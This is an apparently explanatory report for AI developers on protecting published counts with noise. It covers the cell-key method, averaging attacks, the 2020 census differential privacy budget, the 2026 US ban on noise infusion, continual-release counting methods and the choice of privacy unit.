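If an agency adds new noise each time someone requests the same figure, readers can average the noise away. The Australian Bureau of Statistics developed the cell-key method to prevent this. The UK's Office for National Statistics used the method for the 2021 census of England and Wales, after swapping some records between areas. The cell-key method changed about 14% of the cells in a typical table by a small amount.

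The agency gives every record a permanent random number, called a record key. To publish a count, it adds up the keys of everyone in the cell and keeps only the last digits of the sum. It uses this result, the cell key, to find the row of a secret table that gives the noise for that count.

For example, suppose a developer has flagged Ana, Ben and Cleo, whose keys are 41, 90 and 73. The keys add up to 204, and if the developer keeps the last two digits, the cell key is 04. If the secret table gives +1 for a count of 3 with that key, the developer publishes 4. It will publish 4 for any table cell that contains exactly these three people, whether the label is "flagged accounts in Malta" or "flagged accounts on the paid plan", so a reader can't remove the change by averaging repeated answers.

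If Dan, whose key is 20, replaces Cleo, the sum becomes 151 and the cell key becomes 51. The developer then looks up a different row of the table, which may give −2 or 0. This helps against differencing because changing one person in the count also changes the noise.

It also means the protection weakens over a series in which the group keeps changing slightly. Suppose a country always has 202 flagged accounts, but each quarter one account drops out and another replaces it, which produces fresh noise. The noise can be any whole number from −2 to 2 with equal probability. A single release gives the exact count 20% of the time, while the rounded average of ten releases gives it about 70% of the time. If nobody joins or leaves, the tenth release reveals nothing new about the size of the group, but ten identical figures suggest that the group hasn't changed.

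Noise with a fixed maximum can also let a reader know for certain that a person was counted. Suppose two cells are identical except that the second may contain one extra person. With noise between −2 and 2, the second published figure can exceed the first by 5 only if the extra person is there and the noise is −2 in the first cell and 2 in the second. If the person is there, this happens in 1 of 25 cases. Under differential privacy, no finite ε covers these cases, so δ would have to cover their probability of 0.04, which is far too large a value for δ.

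### The averaging attack on TableBuilder

TableBuilder is the Australian Bureau of Statistics' online tool for making tables from census data. Users choose the categories, and the tool adds cell-key noise and returns zero for very small groups. In *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2020), Hassan Jameel Asghar and Dali Kaafar showed how users of a tool like this can remove the noise without asking for the same cell twice.

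The attacker looks for pairs of questions whose true answers add up to the same number. To find out how many people in a town have a certain occupation, the attacker can ask how many of them were born in Australia or New Zealand and how many were born elsewhere, then add the two answers. The next pair splits the same people differently. Each question covers a different set of people, so each answer has different noise, but every pair adds up to the true count plus two noise values.

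A characteristic with eight categories can split a group in two in 127 ways. If the noise is again between −2 and 2, the sum of each pair of counts has a standard deviation of 2. Averaging the sums of all 127 pairs, which takes 254 questions, reduces the standard deviation to 0.18. The average, rounded to a whole number, is then correct about 99.5% of the time, as long as no count is small enough for the tool to replace it with zero.

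Asghar and Kaafar also showed how to find the maximum noise if the agency keeps it secret. Neither attack needs prior knowledge about the people in the data. An attacker can recover the true distribution of any characteristic by repeating the averaging attack for every category, and once the attacker has exact counts, the differencing attacks work again.

Publishing a fixed set of tables is safer for a developer than letting readers build their own, because readers can't choose 254 questions to ask. But even fixed tables often break down one total by country, by plan and by reason. Each breakdown gives readers another estimate of the total, and every release that covers the same accounts adds more.

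### Permanent noise factors

The US Quarterly Workforce Indicators show jobs, hiring and earnings by local area, industry and type of worker. The Census Bureau compiles them mainly from state unemployment-insurance records. The Economic Innovation Group's *A new threat to economic data* says that adding noise makes such detailed tables possible.

The Bureau adds noise by assigning each employer a secret random factor and multiplying the employer's figures by that same factor every quarter. The factor is never close to 1, so the published data always differ from the real data by at least a certain percentage. Because a factor is as likely to raise a figure as to lower it, the errors largely cancel out in areas with many employers.

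Suppose an employer has a permanent factor of 1.08 and is alone in its industry and county. Its 500 workers appear as 540 in every release, so averaging ten releases still gives 540. The factor doesn't depend on who works there, so this protection lasts as the workforce changes, whereas with cell keys it would be lost.

Growth rates, however, remain exact. If the employer grows from 500 workers to 600, the published figure rises from 540 to 648, and both increases are 20%. This is useful to economists, but it also reveals layoffs that an employer may want to hide. The factor also stops protecting the employer once a reader knows one true figure. If the company says in a press release that it had 500 workers in March, anyone can divide 540 by 500 to get the factor, then use it to recover the true figure for every other quarter.

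An AI developer could apply such factors to the number of requests from each business customer. They don't suit a count of people, because each person contributes exactly 1. Multiplying that by 1.08 gives a figure that readers will still recognise as one person.

### A privacy budget for the 2020 census

None of these methods limits what readers can learn from all the tables combined. Census Bureau researchers note that suppression and swapping were not designed to defend against reconstruction. After the Bureau reconstructed records from its own 2010 tables, it tried several alternatives and chose differential privacy. According to Desfontaines, differential privacy kept the statistics most useful among the options that prevented the attack.

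For the tables that states use to draw electoral districts, the Bureau set a total ε of 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing units, with δ at one in ten billion. These are large values. At ε = 17.14, the formula allows one person's answers to make a published result up to about 28 million times more likely. This worst-case limit applies to a person's entire record across all the tables. Facts that only the most local tables could reveal have much stronger protection because the Bureau allocated little of the budget to those tables.

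The Bureau first divided the budget among geographic levels. It tracked the budget in rho, a related measure that is more convenient for Gaussian noise and also adds up across releases. The total rho for data on people was 2.56. The last column shows the standard deviation the noise in each cell would have had if the Bureau had used a level's whole share on one table.

| Geographic level | Share of the budget for people | Noise if spent on one table |
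|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.5% | 3.9 |
| State | 35.1% | 1.1 |
| County | 10.9% | 1.9 |
| Tract (about 4,000 people) | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| Block group | 30.6% | 1.1 |
| Block | 4.0% | 3.1 |

The Bureau divided each share again among several tables, such as race alone, or race combined with ethnicity and voting age. A table that gets a tenth of the block-level share has noise with a standard deviation of about 10, which is large for a block with 20 residents. The National Academies' *Census Data Field Guide for Transportation Applications* (2025) explains that the Bureau worked from the top down to keep the data useful for drawing districts and allocating funds.

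The noisy counts were inconsistent with one another, and some were negative. The Bureau therefore adjusted them, from the nation down to blocks, so that every count was a non-negative whole number and the counts for smaller areas added up to those for larger ones. It kept each state's total population and each block's number of housing units exact.

The correction creates its own bias. Suppose all 100 people in an area live on one of its five blocks, and the area's total is already fixed at 100.

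| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| With noise | 4 | −2 | 1 | −4 | 98 |
| Corrected | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The corrected row is the closest set of counts to the noisy row that has no negative numbers and adds up to 100. The noise is as likely to be negative as positive, but an empty block can only gain people because its corrected count can't fall below zero. Since the total is fixed, the full block must lose any people that an empty block gains. Corrections like this tend to move people from crowded places to empty ones.

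### How accurate were the results?

The Bureau's target was for the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population to be within five percentage points of the census count at least 95% of the time in any area with 500 or more people. In tests on 2010 data, the final settings met this target for block groups with as few as 450 to 499 people, and for towns and similar places with as few as 200 to 249.

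Data for individual blocks were less reliable, so the Bureau advised users to combine blocks into larger areas. In 2022, the *New York Times* reported that the census showed 14 people living on a Chicago block that consists entirely of a bend in the river.

Christopher Kenny, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested an early version of the Census Bureau's system and concluded that its data made it impossible to draw districts with populations as equal as the courts expect. They also found that it tended to undercount areas with a mix of races or parties. The Bureau then raised the ε for data on people from 10.3 to 17.14, so the published data are more accurate than the data they tested. Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy, but in June 2021 a panel of federal judges refused to block it.

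Some of these errors seemed new only because people could now see them. Swapping had also changed the local data since 1990, but the Bureau kept the details secret. With differential privacy, it could publish the method. In 2023 it also released the noisy counts from before the correction, which researchers can use to avoid the bias. The Tax Policy Center's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* credits the new approach with more detailed tables and more open reporting of how privacy protection affects data quality.

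The census also had errors besides noise. The Bureau's follow-up survey estimated that the census had missed a net 4.99% of Hispanic residents. In large areas, this undercount matters far more than noise of a few people, but on a small block the noise can easily be the bigger problem.

### The June 2026 ban on noise

On 4 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce banned the use of noise in statistics from two of its agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US gross domestic product. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) states that noise infusion "shall not be used for any statistical product". It makes coarsening the preferred method and suppression a last resort, for cases where the law rules out coarsening or where coarsening would badly damage a statistic's accuracy or usefulness.

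The agencies' legal duty to keep answers confidential still applies. The order covers only new publications, so the 2020 census stays as it is. Outside researchers with access to confidential data can still use noise in papers that carry a disclaimer, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026).

The Census Bureau interprets "noise" to include swapping, as well as synthetic data when used as the final layer of protection. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) explains that random rounding is still allowed, except for the 2030 census, and that each use needs approval. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) describes the permitted random methods as those that leave individual records intact. This distinction is odd, because adding Laplace noise to a total also leaves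 the records intact and, like the permitted methods, makes the published figure depend on chance.

#### The case for the ban

The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) notes that the order gives no reason for the change. The Census Bureau has since cited concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. A Commerce Department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but didn't respond when asked for examples (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026).

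At a statisticians' conference in Boston on 2 August, Census Bureau leaders argued that noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain to users. A related argument made there was that people can see and allow for a blank cell or a broad category, but can't see how much noise a number contains. This argument has some merit, because a town may have no way to tell that its published population figure is wrong, whereas a blank would not mislead anyone.

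BEA is an example of coarsening working well. It had researched adding noise and was about to adopt it when the order came out. It switched to aggregation and rounding instead, and reports that this lets it publish more data while protecting companies' survey answers. That is plausible where an agency can publish a rounded number instead of leaving a cell blank. BEA's experience doesn't show how coarsening would affect census tables, which cover far smaller groups in far more detail.

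#### The case against it

Critics reply that agencies must still choose between accuracy and privacy under the ban, but with worse tools. Rounding a count to the nearest ten changes it by 2.5 on average, while Laplace noise with ε = 0.5 changes it by 2 and provides a privacy guarantee that rounding lacks. The noise is occasionally much larger, but a user who knows its distribution can allow for that.

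Jarosz and her co-authors report that many data users expected less privacy, less usable data, or both. John Abowd, who led the reconstruction of the 2010 census, told NPR that the change was "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically". When asked whether some political mapmakers might find such data unusable, he replied that most probably would.

People also disagree about who should make this decision. Michael Hawes, the Census Bureau statistician who chaired the Boston session, called the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision". Several people in the audience accepted that, but objected that the choice of statistical method is technical and belongs to the agency's experts. Both points seem partly right. As Hart argues, the choice of ε was a policy decision that the Bureau had long presented as technical. But a department can put accuracy first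 without banning one of the methods for achieving it.

Some critics suspect that the order is politically motivated. Jarosz and colleagues cite leaked plans for the 2030 census that use the order to justify dropping questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Bureau officials deny that the order has political aims, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

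#### What will be lost

Accounts of the Boston session conflict. Hart, who attended, was assured that no statistical products would be discontinued. Talking Points Memo, citing attendees' notes, reported that officials had confirmed they would pull entire data sets. Both accounts could be true if a product survives but loses many of its tables. Hawes told the audience that consequences were "unavoidable."

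The losses will probably be greatest for small places and small groups. Panelists pointed out that the last noise-free file for drawing electoral districts was from 1980. It had less detail on race than later files and no count of people old enough to vote, and it covered blocks only in some areas.

The order has already delayed the American Community Survey, a yearly survey on subjects such as income, housing and language. On 4 August, the Census Bureau (2026) left the release date for the 2025 results open while it looked for a method that complied. It later scheduled them for 29 October, according to a Census Bureau (2026) notice to journalists. On 4 December, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing the survey's five-year estimates for 2021 to 2025 in January 2027.

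Those estimates will combine four years of data protected under the old methods with one year protected under the new ones. The 2029 file will be the first five-year file without any added noise. Until then, each new file will share four of its five years with the previous one, and the Bureau will have to check what readers can learn by comparing the two.

The Bureau will keep adding noise to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators until its agreements with twelve states change, because those agreements, under which the states supply their records, require it. It will go back to suppression for the Quarterly Financial Report, and it is still looking for a replacement for the noise in its yearly figures on local businesses.

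For the 2030 census, the Bureau has abandoned its earlier research plan and intends to publish trial data in mid-2027. It has not yet decided how it will measure the risk of reconstruction without noise. NPR notes that the department could revoke the order before 2030.

### What AI developers can and cannot copy

The order doesn't apply to private companies, so AI developers can still use every method described here. The Census Bureau has a Disclosure Review Board that checks publications before release. A developer could set up a similar board and have it keep the log of past releases.

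The 2020 census also shows why a developer should decide which tables to publish before deciding how much noise to add. A developer that knows which figures matter most can give them the largest share of the privacy budget. If it adjusts the noisy counts to make them add up, it should also publish the noisy counts from before the adjustment, since this doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Someone accountable should choose ε and explain the choice publicly.

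Other parts of the agencies' approach depend on conditions that companies don't have. The *2020 census disclosure avoidance handbook* explains that US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that identifies the information a particular person or business provided. Employees who disclose confidential answers can go to prison for up to five years. Government guidance also directs agencies to consider what readers could learn by combining a release with other information. Developers have duties under privacy law and their own privacy policies, but they can rewrite those policies, and some laws require them to publish exact counts.

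Agencies also follow schedules they set long in advance. The census happens once a decade, so the Bureau can use a large ε for it and collect new answers before it has to do so again. A developer that used an ε of 17.14 every quarter on data about the same people would reach a total of about 686 in ten years. Its categories are also likely to change more often than an agency's, because it will launch products and retrain its misuse classifiers between releases.

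Finally, the Census Bureau knows roughly whom it is counting. It has a list of addresses and tries to count each resident once. It could also publish exact state populations because it had decided that those totals were safe to release. An AI developer sees accounts, and may not know when one person has several or when several people share one. It can give each account a permanent key or noise factor, but someone who closes an account and opens another will get a new key or factor.

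## Adding noise to counts that are updated over time

Privacy losses add up when a developer keeps republishing noisy figures about the same people, but running totals of events are easier to protect. For example, if a total counts bans and nobody is banned twice, each quarter adds only people who weren't already counted.

Continual release means publishing updated statistics on growing data, with one privacy guarantee covering the whole series. Cynthia Dwork, Moni Naor, Toniann Pitassi and Guy Rothblum introduced the idea in 2010, and Hubert Chan, Elaine Shi and Dawn Song developed it independently at about the same time. In the standard version, each person causes at most one event, and at every step the publisher releases the number of events so far.

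The formula for differential privacy stays the same, but the output M(D) is now the complete list of published totals, and D and D′ differ in one event. The guarantee therefore holds even if a reader saves every release and subtracts, averages or otherwise combines them. Someone who causes several events needs more protection, as does an account that can enter and leave a count of distinct accounts.

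### Three ways to publish a running total

Suppose a developer publishes the number of accounts it has banned for weapons violations in a small country since the series began.

The simplest method is to add Laplace noise to each quarter's count and publish the sum of the noisy counts so far. One person's ban affects only one quarter's count, so with noise of scale 1/ε, the privacy guarantee for the whole series is ε, however long it runs. Publishing the running totals doesn't weaken this guarantee because they are computed only from the noisy counts. But the error grows over time, because after t quarters the total includes t independent noise values, which give its error a standard deviation of √(2t)/ε.

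The developer could instead add separate noise to every running total. The errors then don't accumulate, but a person banned in the first quarter is counted in that quarter's total and every later one. Over 20 releases, that person can change the published figures by 20 in all, so each total needs noise of scale 20/ε.

The binary tree mechanism is a compromise between these two methods. The developer counts the bans in single quarters, and also in blocks of two, four and eight quarters:

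```
Eight quarters                  27
Four quarters           14              13
Two quarters        8       6       7       6
One quarter       3   5   2   4   6   1   4   2
```

The developer adds noise to each of these numbers once and reuses the noisy values. To publish the total after seven quarters, it adds the noisy versions of 14 (quarters one to four), 7 (quarters five and six) and 4 (quarter seven). The true total is 25, and the published one contains three noise values instead of seven. The developer can calculate each block as soon as the block's last quarter ends.

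A ban in the sixth quarter counts towards four numbers in the tree: the 1, the 7, the 13 and the 27. The sensitivity is therefore 4, and each number needs noise of scale 4/ε. Doubling the length of the series adds one level to the tree, which raises the sensitivity by only 1.

*Count on Your Elders* (Andersson, Pagh and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula. For a series of T releases, the tree has h levels, where h is log₂(T + 1) rounded up. Each number gets Laplace noise of scale h/ε, which has a variance of 2h²/ε². The total at time t includes one noise value for each 1 in the binary form of t. Seven is 111 in binary, so the total after seven quarters includes three noise values.

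### Five years of quarters, or five years of days

The table compares the three methods over five years, with ε = 1 for the whole series and one event per person. It shows the standard deviation of the noise in the running total.

| Method | 20 quarterly releases | 1,826 daily releases |
|---|---|---|
| Noise each period, then add up | 6.3 | 60 |
| Separate noise on every total | 28 | 2,582 |
| Binary tree, final total | 10 | 35 |
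| Binary tree, noisiest total | 14 | 49 |

For 20 quarters, adding up the noisy quarterly counts is the best method. The tree has five levels, so each of its numbers has noise with a standard deviation of 7.1, more than the 6.3 that adding up produces after all 20 quarters. The tree's final total is the sum of two such numbers, because 20 is 10100 in binary. Its total after 15 quarters is the noisiest because it is the sum of four.

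Adding separate noise to each running total makes every figure much less accurate than adding up noisy quarterly counts would, without gaining any privacy. If there were no new bans after the first quarter, a reader could average the 20 published totals and reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 28 to 6.3, the same as on the final total when noisy quarterly counts are added up.

For daily releases, the tree is better than adding up, but only once the series is long. The tree's noisiest total doesn't become less noisy than the last added-up total until there are about 900 releases, and it is briefly noisier again at 1,024, when the tree needs another level. A quarterly publisher would take 225 years to reach 900 releases. These comparisons don't depend on ε, since halving it doubles every figure in the table.

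Adding up the quarterly counts also gives the most accurate count for the latest quarter, which may interest readers more than the running total. The noise in that count has a standard deviation of 1.4, compared with 7.1 in the bottom row of the tree.

### With Gaussian noise

The tree becomes useful much sooner with Gaussian noise, because the noise grows by a factor of √5 instead of 5 when each ban counts towards five levels. With ε just below 1 and δ at one in a million, the formula for Gaussian noise given earlier requires a standard deviation of 5.3 for a sensitivity of 1. *A Unifying Framework for Differentially Private Sums under Continual Observation* (2023) uses a more cautious formula with √2 times as much noise, but this affects all the methods equally.

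After 20 quarters, adding up the noisy quarterly counts gives a total whose noise has a standard deviation of 23.7. Adding separate noise to each running total gives the same figure, as does the tree method for its noisiest total. With 21 or more releases, the tree's noisiest total is always less noisy than the last total from adding up. Over 1,826 daily releases, the tree's standard deviation is at most 56, while the other two methods reach 226.

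A quarterly publisher still doesn't need to switch to Gaussian noise and a tree, because adding up counts with Laplace noise gives 6.3 after 20 quarters and needs no δ. Even for daily data, the binary tree is slightly better with Laplace noise than with Gaussian noise, with a maximum of 49 instead of 56. With this δ, Gaussian noise improves the binary tree only in series of more than 16,000 releases.

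### Matrix factorization

All three methods are special cases of a more general one. Write the counts for each period as a column of numbers x. The running totals are then A multiplied by x, where A is a square table, or matrix, with 1s on and below the diagonal and 0s above it. The publisher chooses two matrices, B and C, whose product is A. It calculates Cx, adds independent noise z, and multiplies the result by B:

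B(Cx + z) = Ax + Bz

The published totals are the true ones plus the noise Bz. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo et al., 2025) explains how to read the two matrices. C determines what the publisher measures, so its largest column determines how much noise privacy requires. B determines how the publisher combines the measurements, so its largest row determines how much of that noise reaches a total. When the publisher adds up noisy periods, C leaves the counts unchanged and B sums them. When it adds separate noise to every total, C has already done the summing, so B changes nothing. For a tree, C calculates the blocks and B selects the ones that make up each total.

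Between these extremes, the publisher can cancel some of its earlier noise. Suppose it adds new noise each quarter and subtracts 78% of the new noise from the quarter before. If the first quarter's noise is +10, the first total is 10 too high, but only 2.2 of that error remains in later totals. This cancellation makes a person's ban easier to detect, so the new noise has to be about 1.6 times as large. Even so, the standard deviation of the total after 20 quarters falls from 23.7 to 11.7.

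Pillutla and colleagues show that the best fraction to cancel is about 1 − 1/√n for n releases. The variance then grows in proportion to √n, compared with n when the publisher adds up independent noise.

The square-root factorization does better still by cancelling a little of the noise from every earlier period. It uses the same matrix for B and C, namely the one that gives A when multiplied by itself. For three quarters, it is:

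```
 1     0     0
1/2    1     0
3/8   1/2    1
```

The bottom-left entry of the product is the bottom row times the first column, 3/8 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 3/8 = 1, which matches A. The next number down the first column is 5/16, and the pattern continues for as many periods as the publisher needs. The total for the third quarter contains that quarter's noise, half of the second quarter's and three eighths of the first's.

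The table gives the standard deviation of the noisiest total, with Gaussian noise at the same ε and δ as before.

| Method | 20 quarterly releases | 1,826 daily releases |
|---|---|---|
| Noise each period, then add up | 23.7 | 226 |
| Binary tree | 23.7 | 56 |
| Cancel part of the previous noise | 11.7 | 35 |
| Square-root factorization | 10.7 | 18 |

The noise from the square-root factorization grows like ln(n)/π, where n is the length of the series, and no other factorization with Gaussian noise can improve on it by more than a small constant. The tree's noise also grows logarithmically, but about 4.5 times as fast.

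Noise designed to cancel out in running totals makes the figures for single periods less accurate. In a 40-step example, Pillutla and colleagues compare independent noise with a factorization optimised for running totals. The factorization lowers the typical error in the totals from 6.02 to 2.34 but raises the error in the individual steps from 1.10 to 1.70.

### Better trees for Laplace noise

The square-root factorization doesn't work well with Laplace noise, because Laplace noise has to scale with the sum of the changes that one person can cause. After 1,826 days, the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of 127, which is worse than simply adding up the noisy daily counts. Andersson and colleagues improve the tree in two other ways.

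Dividing each block of periods into more than two parts reduces the number of levels in the tree. The publisher can also use fewer noise values by subtracting. Suppose a tree divides nine periods into three blocks of three. To find the total after eight periods, the publisher could add two blocks and two single periods, which involves four noise values. Subtracting the ninth period from the nine-period total involves only two. The publisher can do this before the ninth period happens, because that period's unknown count cancels out and both noise values can be drawn in advance.

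The next table uses their formulas with ε = 1. For each series length, it uses the number of branches that makes the noisiest total as accurate as possible.

| Series | Adding up | Tree with subtraction | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 quarters | 6.3 | 6.9 | 7 |
| 40 quarters | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9 |
| 60 months | 11.0 | 8.9 | 11 |
| 1,826 days | 60 | 20 | 17 |

A developer that publishes quarterly for five years can add noise to each quarter's count and add up the noisy counts. Over ten years, a tree-based method would reduce the noise by a tenth, which hardly justifies using a method that is harder to explain and check. But for a dashboard that updates daily, it reduces the noise by two thirds.

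After five years, the noise in the same total has a standard deviation of 6.3 if the developer published quarterly, but 20 if it published daily, even with the best of these trees. A developer with no strong reason to publish daily figures would do better to publish less often.

Gaussian noise isn't always the better choice for long series. Over all 1,826 days, the 17-way tree's typical error is about 14.5, compared with 17.5 for the square-root factorization, and the tree needs no δ. Its noisiest total is slightly worse, at 20 compared with 18. Andersson and colleagues prove that, for very long series, their tree has a lower average squared error than the best known Gaussian method when δ is below roughly 1/T^0.92. Many publishers meet this condition because they usually choose a very small δ.

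### How much better could these methods get?

In 2026, two groups of researchers proved that no method can improve on the tree method by more than a constant factor. The question had been open for 16 years.

*The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proves lower bounds on the largest error that a publisher should expect anywhere in a series of n releases. Under pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, this error must grow at least in proportion to (log n)²/ε, whereas the previous lower bound was only log n. Under approximate differential privacy, where δ is above zero, it must grow at least in proportion to (log n)^(3/2) for fixed ε and a small fixed δ. The approximate result dates from a July version by Bairaktari and Larsen, and the pure result was added by September.

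The binary tree's largest error grows at exactly these rates. With Laplace noise, the noise in each number in the tree is proportional to log n. Each total combines at most about log n of these numbers, so its standard deviation grows like log n × √(log n). The largest error among n totals is greater than a typical one by a factor of about √(log n), which gives (log n)². With Gaussian noise, the noise in each number is proportional to √(log n), so the largest error grows like (log n)^(3/2).

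These are slow rates of growth. If a series grows from a million releases to a trillion, log n doubles and (log n)² quadruples, while the noise from adding up becomes a thousand times as large.

The lower bounds hold even if the publisher knows all the data in advance, so the difficulty comes from having to publish every running total accurately.

Harrison and Leeman (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, reached the result for pure differential privacy at the same time and extended it to every δ up to 1/4. Their most practical finding is that allowing a δ below 1/n doesn't help, because the largest error must still grow like (log n)². The earlier result for a fixed δ leaves this open. They also prove that the average squared error must grow like (log n)³ for such a δ, so the binary tree with Laplace noise is optimal by that measure too, up to a constant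 factor.

In the proof, an attacker tries to find one altered stretch of k steps in a series. The attacker knows what the altered data would look like, but not where the stretch is. The attacker subtracts the running totals of the altered data from the published ones, which leaves the publisher's noise plus a step of size k that begins at the altered stretch. The attacker then divides the series into four parts, compares the noise in different parts to judge where the step is, and divides again. If the noise is small, this search usually finds the altered stretch.

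Differential privacy limits how often such a search can succeed. When δ is zero, changing k steps can make any result at most e^(kε) times as likely, and without those changes the search would almost never point to the right place. If the totals are too accurate, the search succeeds more often than this limit allows, so no differentially private method can be that accurate.

Harrison and Leeman used GPT-6 Astra and several Gemini models to find key parts of the proof, starting from Bairaktari and Larsen's July paper. Upadhyay (2026) credits the proof to Astra in *On GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on Differentially Private Continual Counting* and fills in steps that the first versions stated without proof.

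#### Why the constants still matter

The lower bounds describe how the error grows, but they put almost no limit on how small it can be in a real series. The constant in Harrison and Leeman's theorem is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, and for ε = 1 their proof covers only series with more than e^5500 releases. For a five-year series, a publisher could improve the tree a great deal without contradicting either paper.

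*Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization* (Arkhipov and Kalinin, 2026) does this for Laplace noise. For long series, the variance of the binary tree's noisiest total is about 2(log₂ n)³/ε². The paper's method reduces the 2 to 0.0778, which makes the variance about 25 times smaller and the standard deviation about five times smaller. The method uses a computer search to find a good factorization for a short series, then combines copies of it to cover longer ones.

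They also prove that no factorization whose entries are all 0 or 1 can get below 0.168. Ordinary trees are factorizations of this kind, because each block is either included in a total or left out. Any method that beats this limit therefore has to subtract blocks or give them fractional weights. It is not known how much further the constant can fall.

### Series with no fixed end

The noise in the tree method depends on the length of the series, but a transparency report usually has no planned last edition. Adding up the noisy quarterly counts avoids this problem because the noise in each quarter doesn't depend on how many quarters follow.

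A publisher that uses a tree can plan for a very long series. A binary tree for 100 years of daily releases has 16 levels instead of the 11 needed for five years, so each of its numbers has about 45% more noise. The extra noise is present from the first day, even if the publisher stops after a year.

Another option is to start a new tree whenever the series doubles in length. The first tree covers one day, the next two, then four, eight and so on. Each person's event falls in only one tree, so the publisher can choose each tree's noise to suit its size. The running total is the sum of all the completed trees and the finished part of the current one. Over the first 1,826 days, the standard deviation is at most 54, compared with 49 for a single tree designed for exactly that period.

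The accuracy then changes abruptly. The noise has a standard deviation of 56 on day 2,046 and 32 on day 2,047, when a tree is complete. A reader who doesn't know this could mistake the change in noise for a change in the number of bans. Chan, Shi and Song proposed a more general version of this approach, which can extend any fixed-length method to an endless series.

Jacobsen and Fawaz (2025), in *Private Continual Counting of Unbounded Streams*, avoid these jumps by modifying the square-root factorization. The original method can't cover an endless series because the squares of the numbers in the first column of its matrix shrink roughly like 1/(πt). Their sum therefore grows without limit, and so does the noise required. Jacobsen and Fawaz make the numbers shrink slightly faster, so that the sum stays finite. For series of up to 2³² releases (nearly 12 million years of daily releases),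 the variance is less than twice that of the original method.

In a November 2026 correction to their paper, they reported that an error in a numerical calculation had made the programs they tested less private than intended. The published totals would have looked normal, so a developer can't rely on the output to reveal such a mistake.

Jacobsen and Fawaz also describe a well-known problem with Apple's use of differential privacy. Outside researchers found that Apple guaranteed privacy only for a single day, while each user's total privacy loss could grow indefinitely. If the same people could be counted in every quarter, a developer that adds noise to each quarter separately would make the same mistake by advertising the quarterly ε as the guarantee for the whole series.

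### Series with few events

All the methods so far add the same amount of noise whether there are three events or three million. If a developer knows in advance that there will be at most three events in five years, it could publish 0 every day and be more accurate than any of the methods in the tables. This would reveal nothing and never be wrong by more than 3, but it would be useless to readers, who want to know whether there were any events at all.

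Between these extremes, a publisher can add less noise by updating the total only when enough new events have occurred. It has to add noise to this decision too, because the timing of an update could otherwise reveal an event. The tree then needs to cover only the updates, not the periods between them.

Bairaktari and colleagues describe the best known bounds on the error in such series. If there are at most m events in n releases, the largest error can be kept to the order of log n + (log m)², or m if that is smaller. No method can do better than the order of log n, or m if that is smaller. When m is small enough, these bounds agree up to a constant factor. But in a daily series with few events, an error proportional to log n can be larger than the count itself, so the published total may not show whether anything happened.

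## Protecting a message, a person or an organisation over many reports

The methods for running totals protect a single event, such as one ban, which is enough if each person can cause only one. But a regular chatbot user may send hundreds of messages a month, appear in every quarterly report and have a second account through an employer. An ε of 0.5 could apply to one message, one person or one organisation, so users learn very little from the number alone. The US standards agency NIST (2023) wrote in a draft guide that ε and the unit of privacy together define the guarantee. It published the final version as *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

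### One user with 600 messages

Suppose a developer publishes how many messages its software flagged for self-harm each month in a small country. It adds Laplace noise with ε = 0.5 and treats one message as the unit of privacy. A single message changes the count by at most 1, and the noise, usually between −6 and 6, hides that change well. In May, a user named Elena sends 600 messages about suicide and the software flags them all. Her messages add 600 to the count, and noise that small hides almost none of the increase.

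The general rule, called group privacy, is that if one message has a guarantee of ε, k messages together have a guarantee of kε. Elena's 600 messages therefore have a guarantee of 600 × 0.5 = 300, and e^300 has 131 digits. To bring her whole month down to 0.5, the developer would have to divide the ε for each message by 600, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise from 2.8 to about 1,700.

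A guarantee that includes a δ can become meaningless at a smaller group size. With ε = 0.5 and a δ of one in a million for each message, the δ for a group exceeds 1 once the group reaches 27 messages, and the formula no longer guarantees any protection.

OpenAI protects single messages in its quarterly ChatGPT statistics. This hides whether the software flagged a person who wrote about suicide only once, but it does much less for someone who wrote about it every night.

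### Larger units

The next table shows how much noise it takes to protect other units. It assumes monthly reports for five years, Laplace noise with ε = 1, conversations of up to 10 messages, and one account per person, with up to 600 messages a month. The middle column gives the noise for a count of flagged messages, and the last column gives it for a count of accounts with at least one flagged message.

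| What the guarantee protects | Standard deviation, messages | Standard deviation, accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| One conversation | 14 | 1.4 |
| One person for one month | 849 | 1.4 |
| One person for any 12 months in a row | 10,200 | 17 |
| One person for all five years | 50,900 | 85 |
| An organisation with 50 seats for one month | 42,400 | 71 |

Protecting a conversation hides everything in one chat, but if a person returns to the subject the next day in a new chat, the bound on their privacy loss across both chats is 2ε. Protecting a person for a month hides everything they did in May, but the bound for May and June together is also 2ε. Only the five-year guarantee covers everything the person did while the series ran.

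An organisation may want to hide that it is a customer, or that 50 of its staff started asking about redundancy law in the same month. If the developer protects each account with ε = 1, the guarantee for all 50 accounts together weakens to ε = 50. The developer could lower this to ε = 5 by counting at most five accounts from each organisation, or it could leave business accounts out of the public count.

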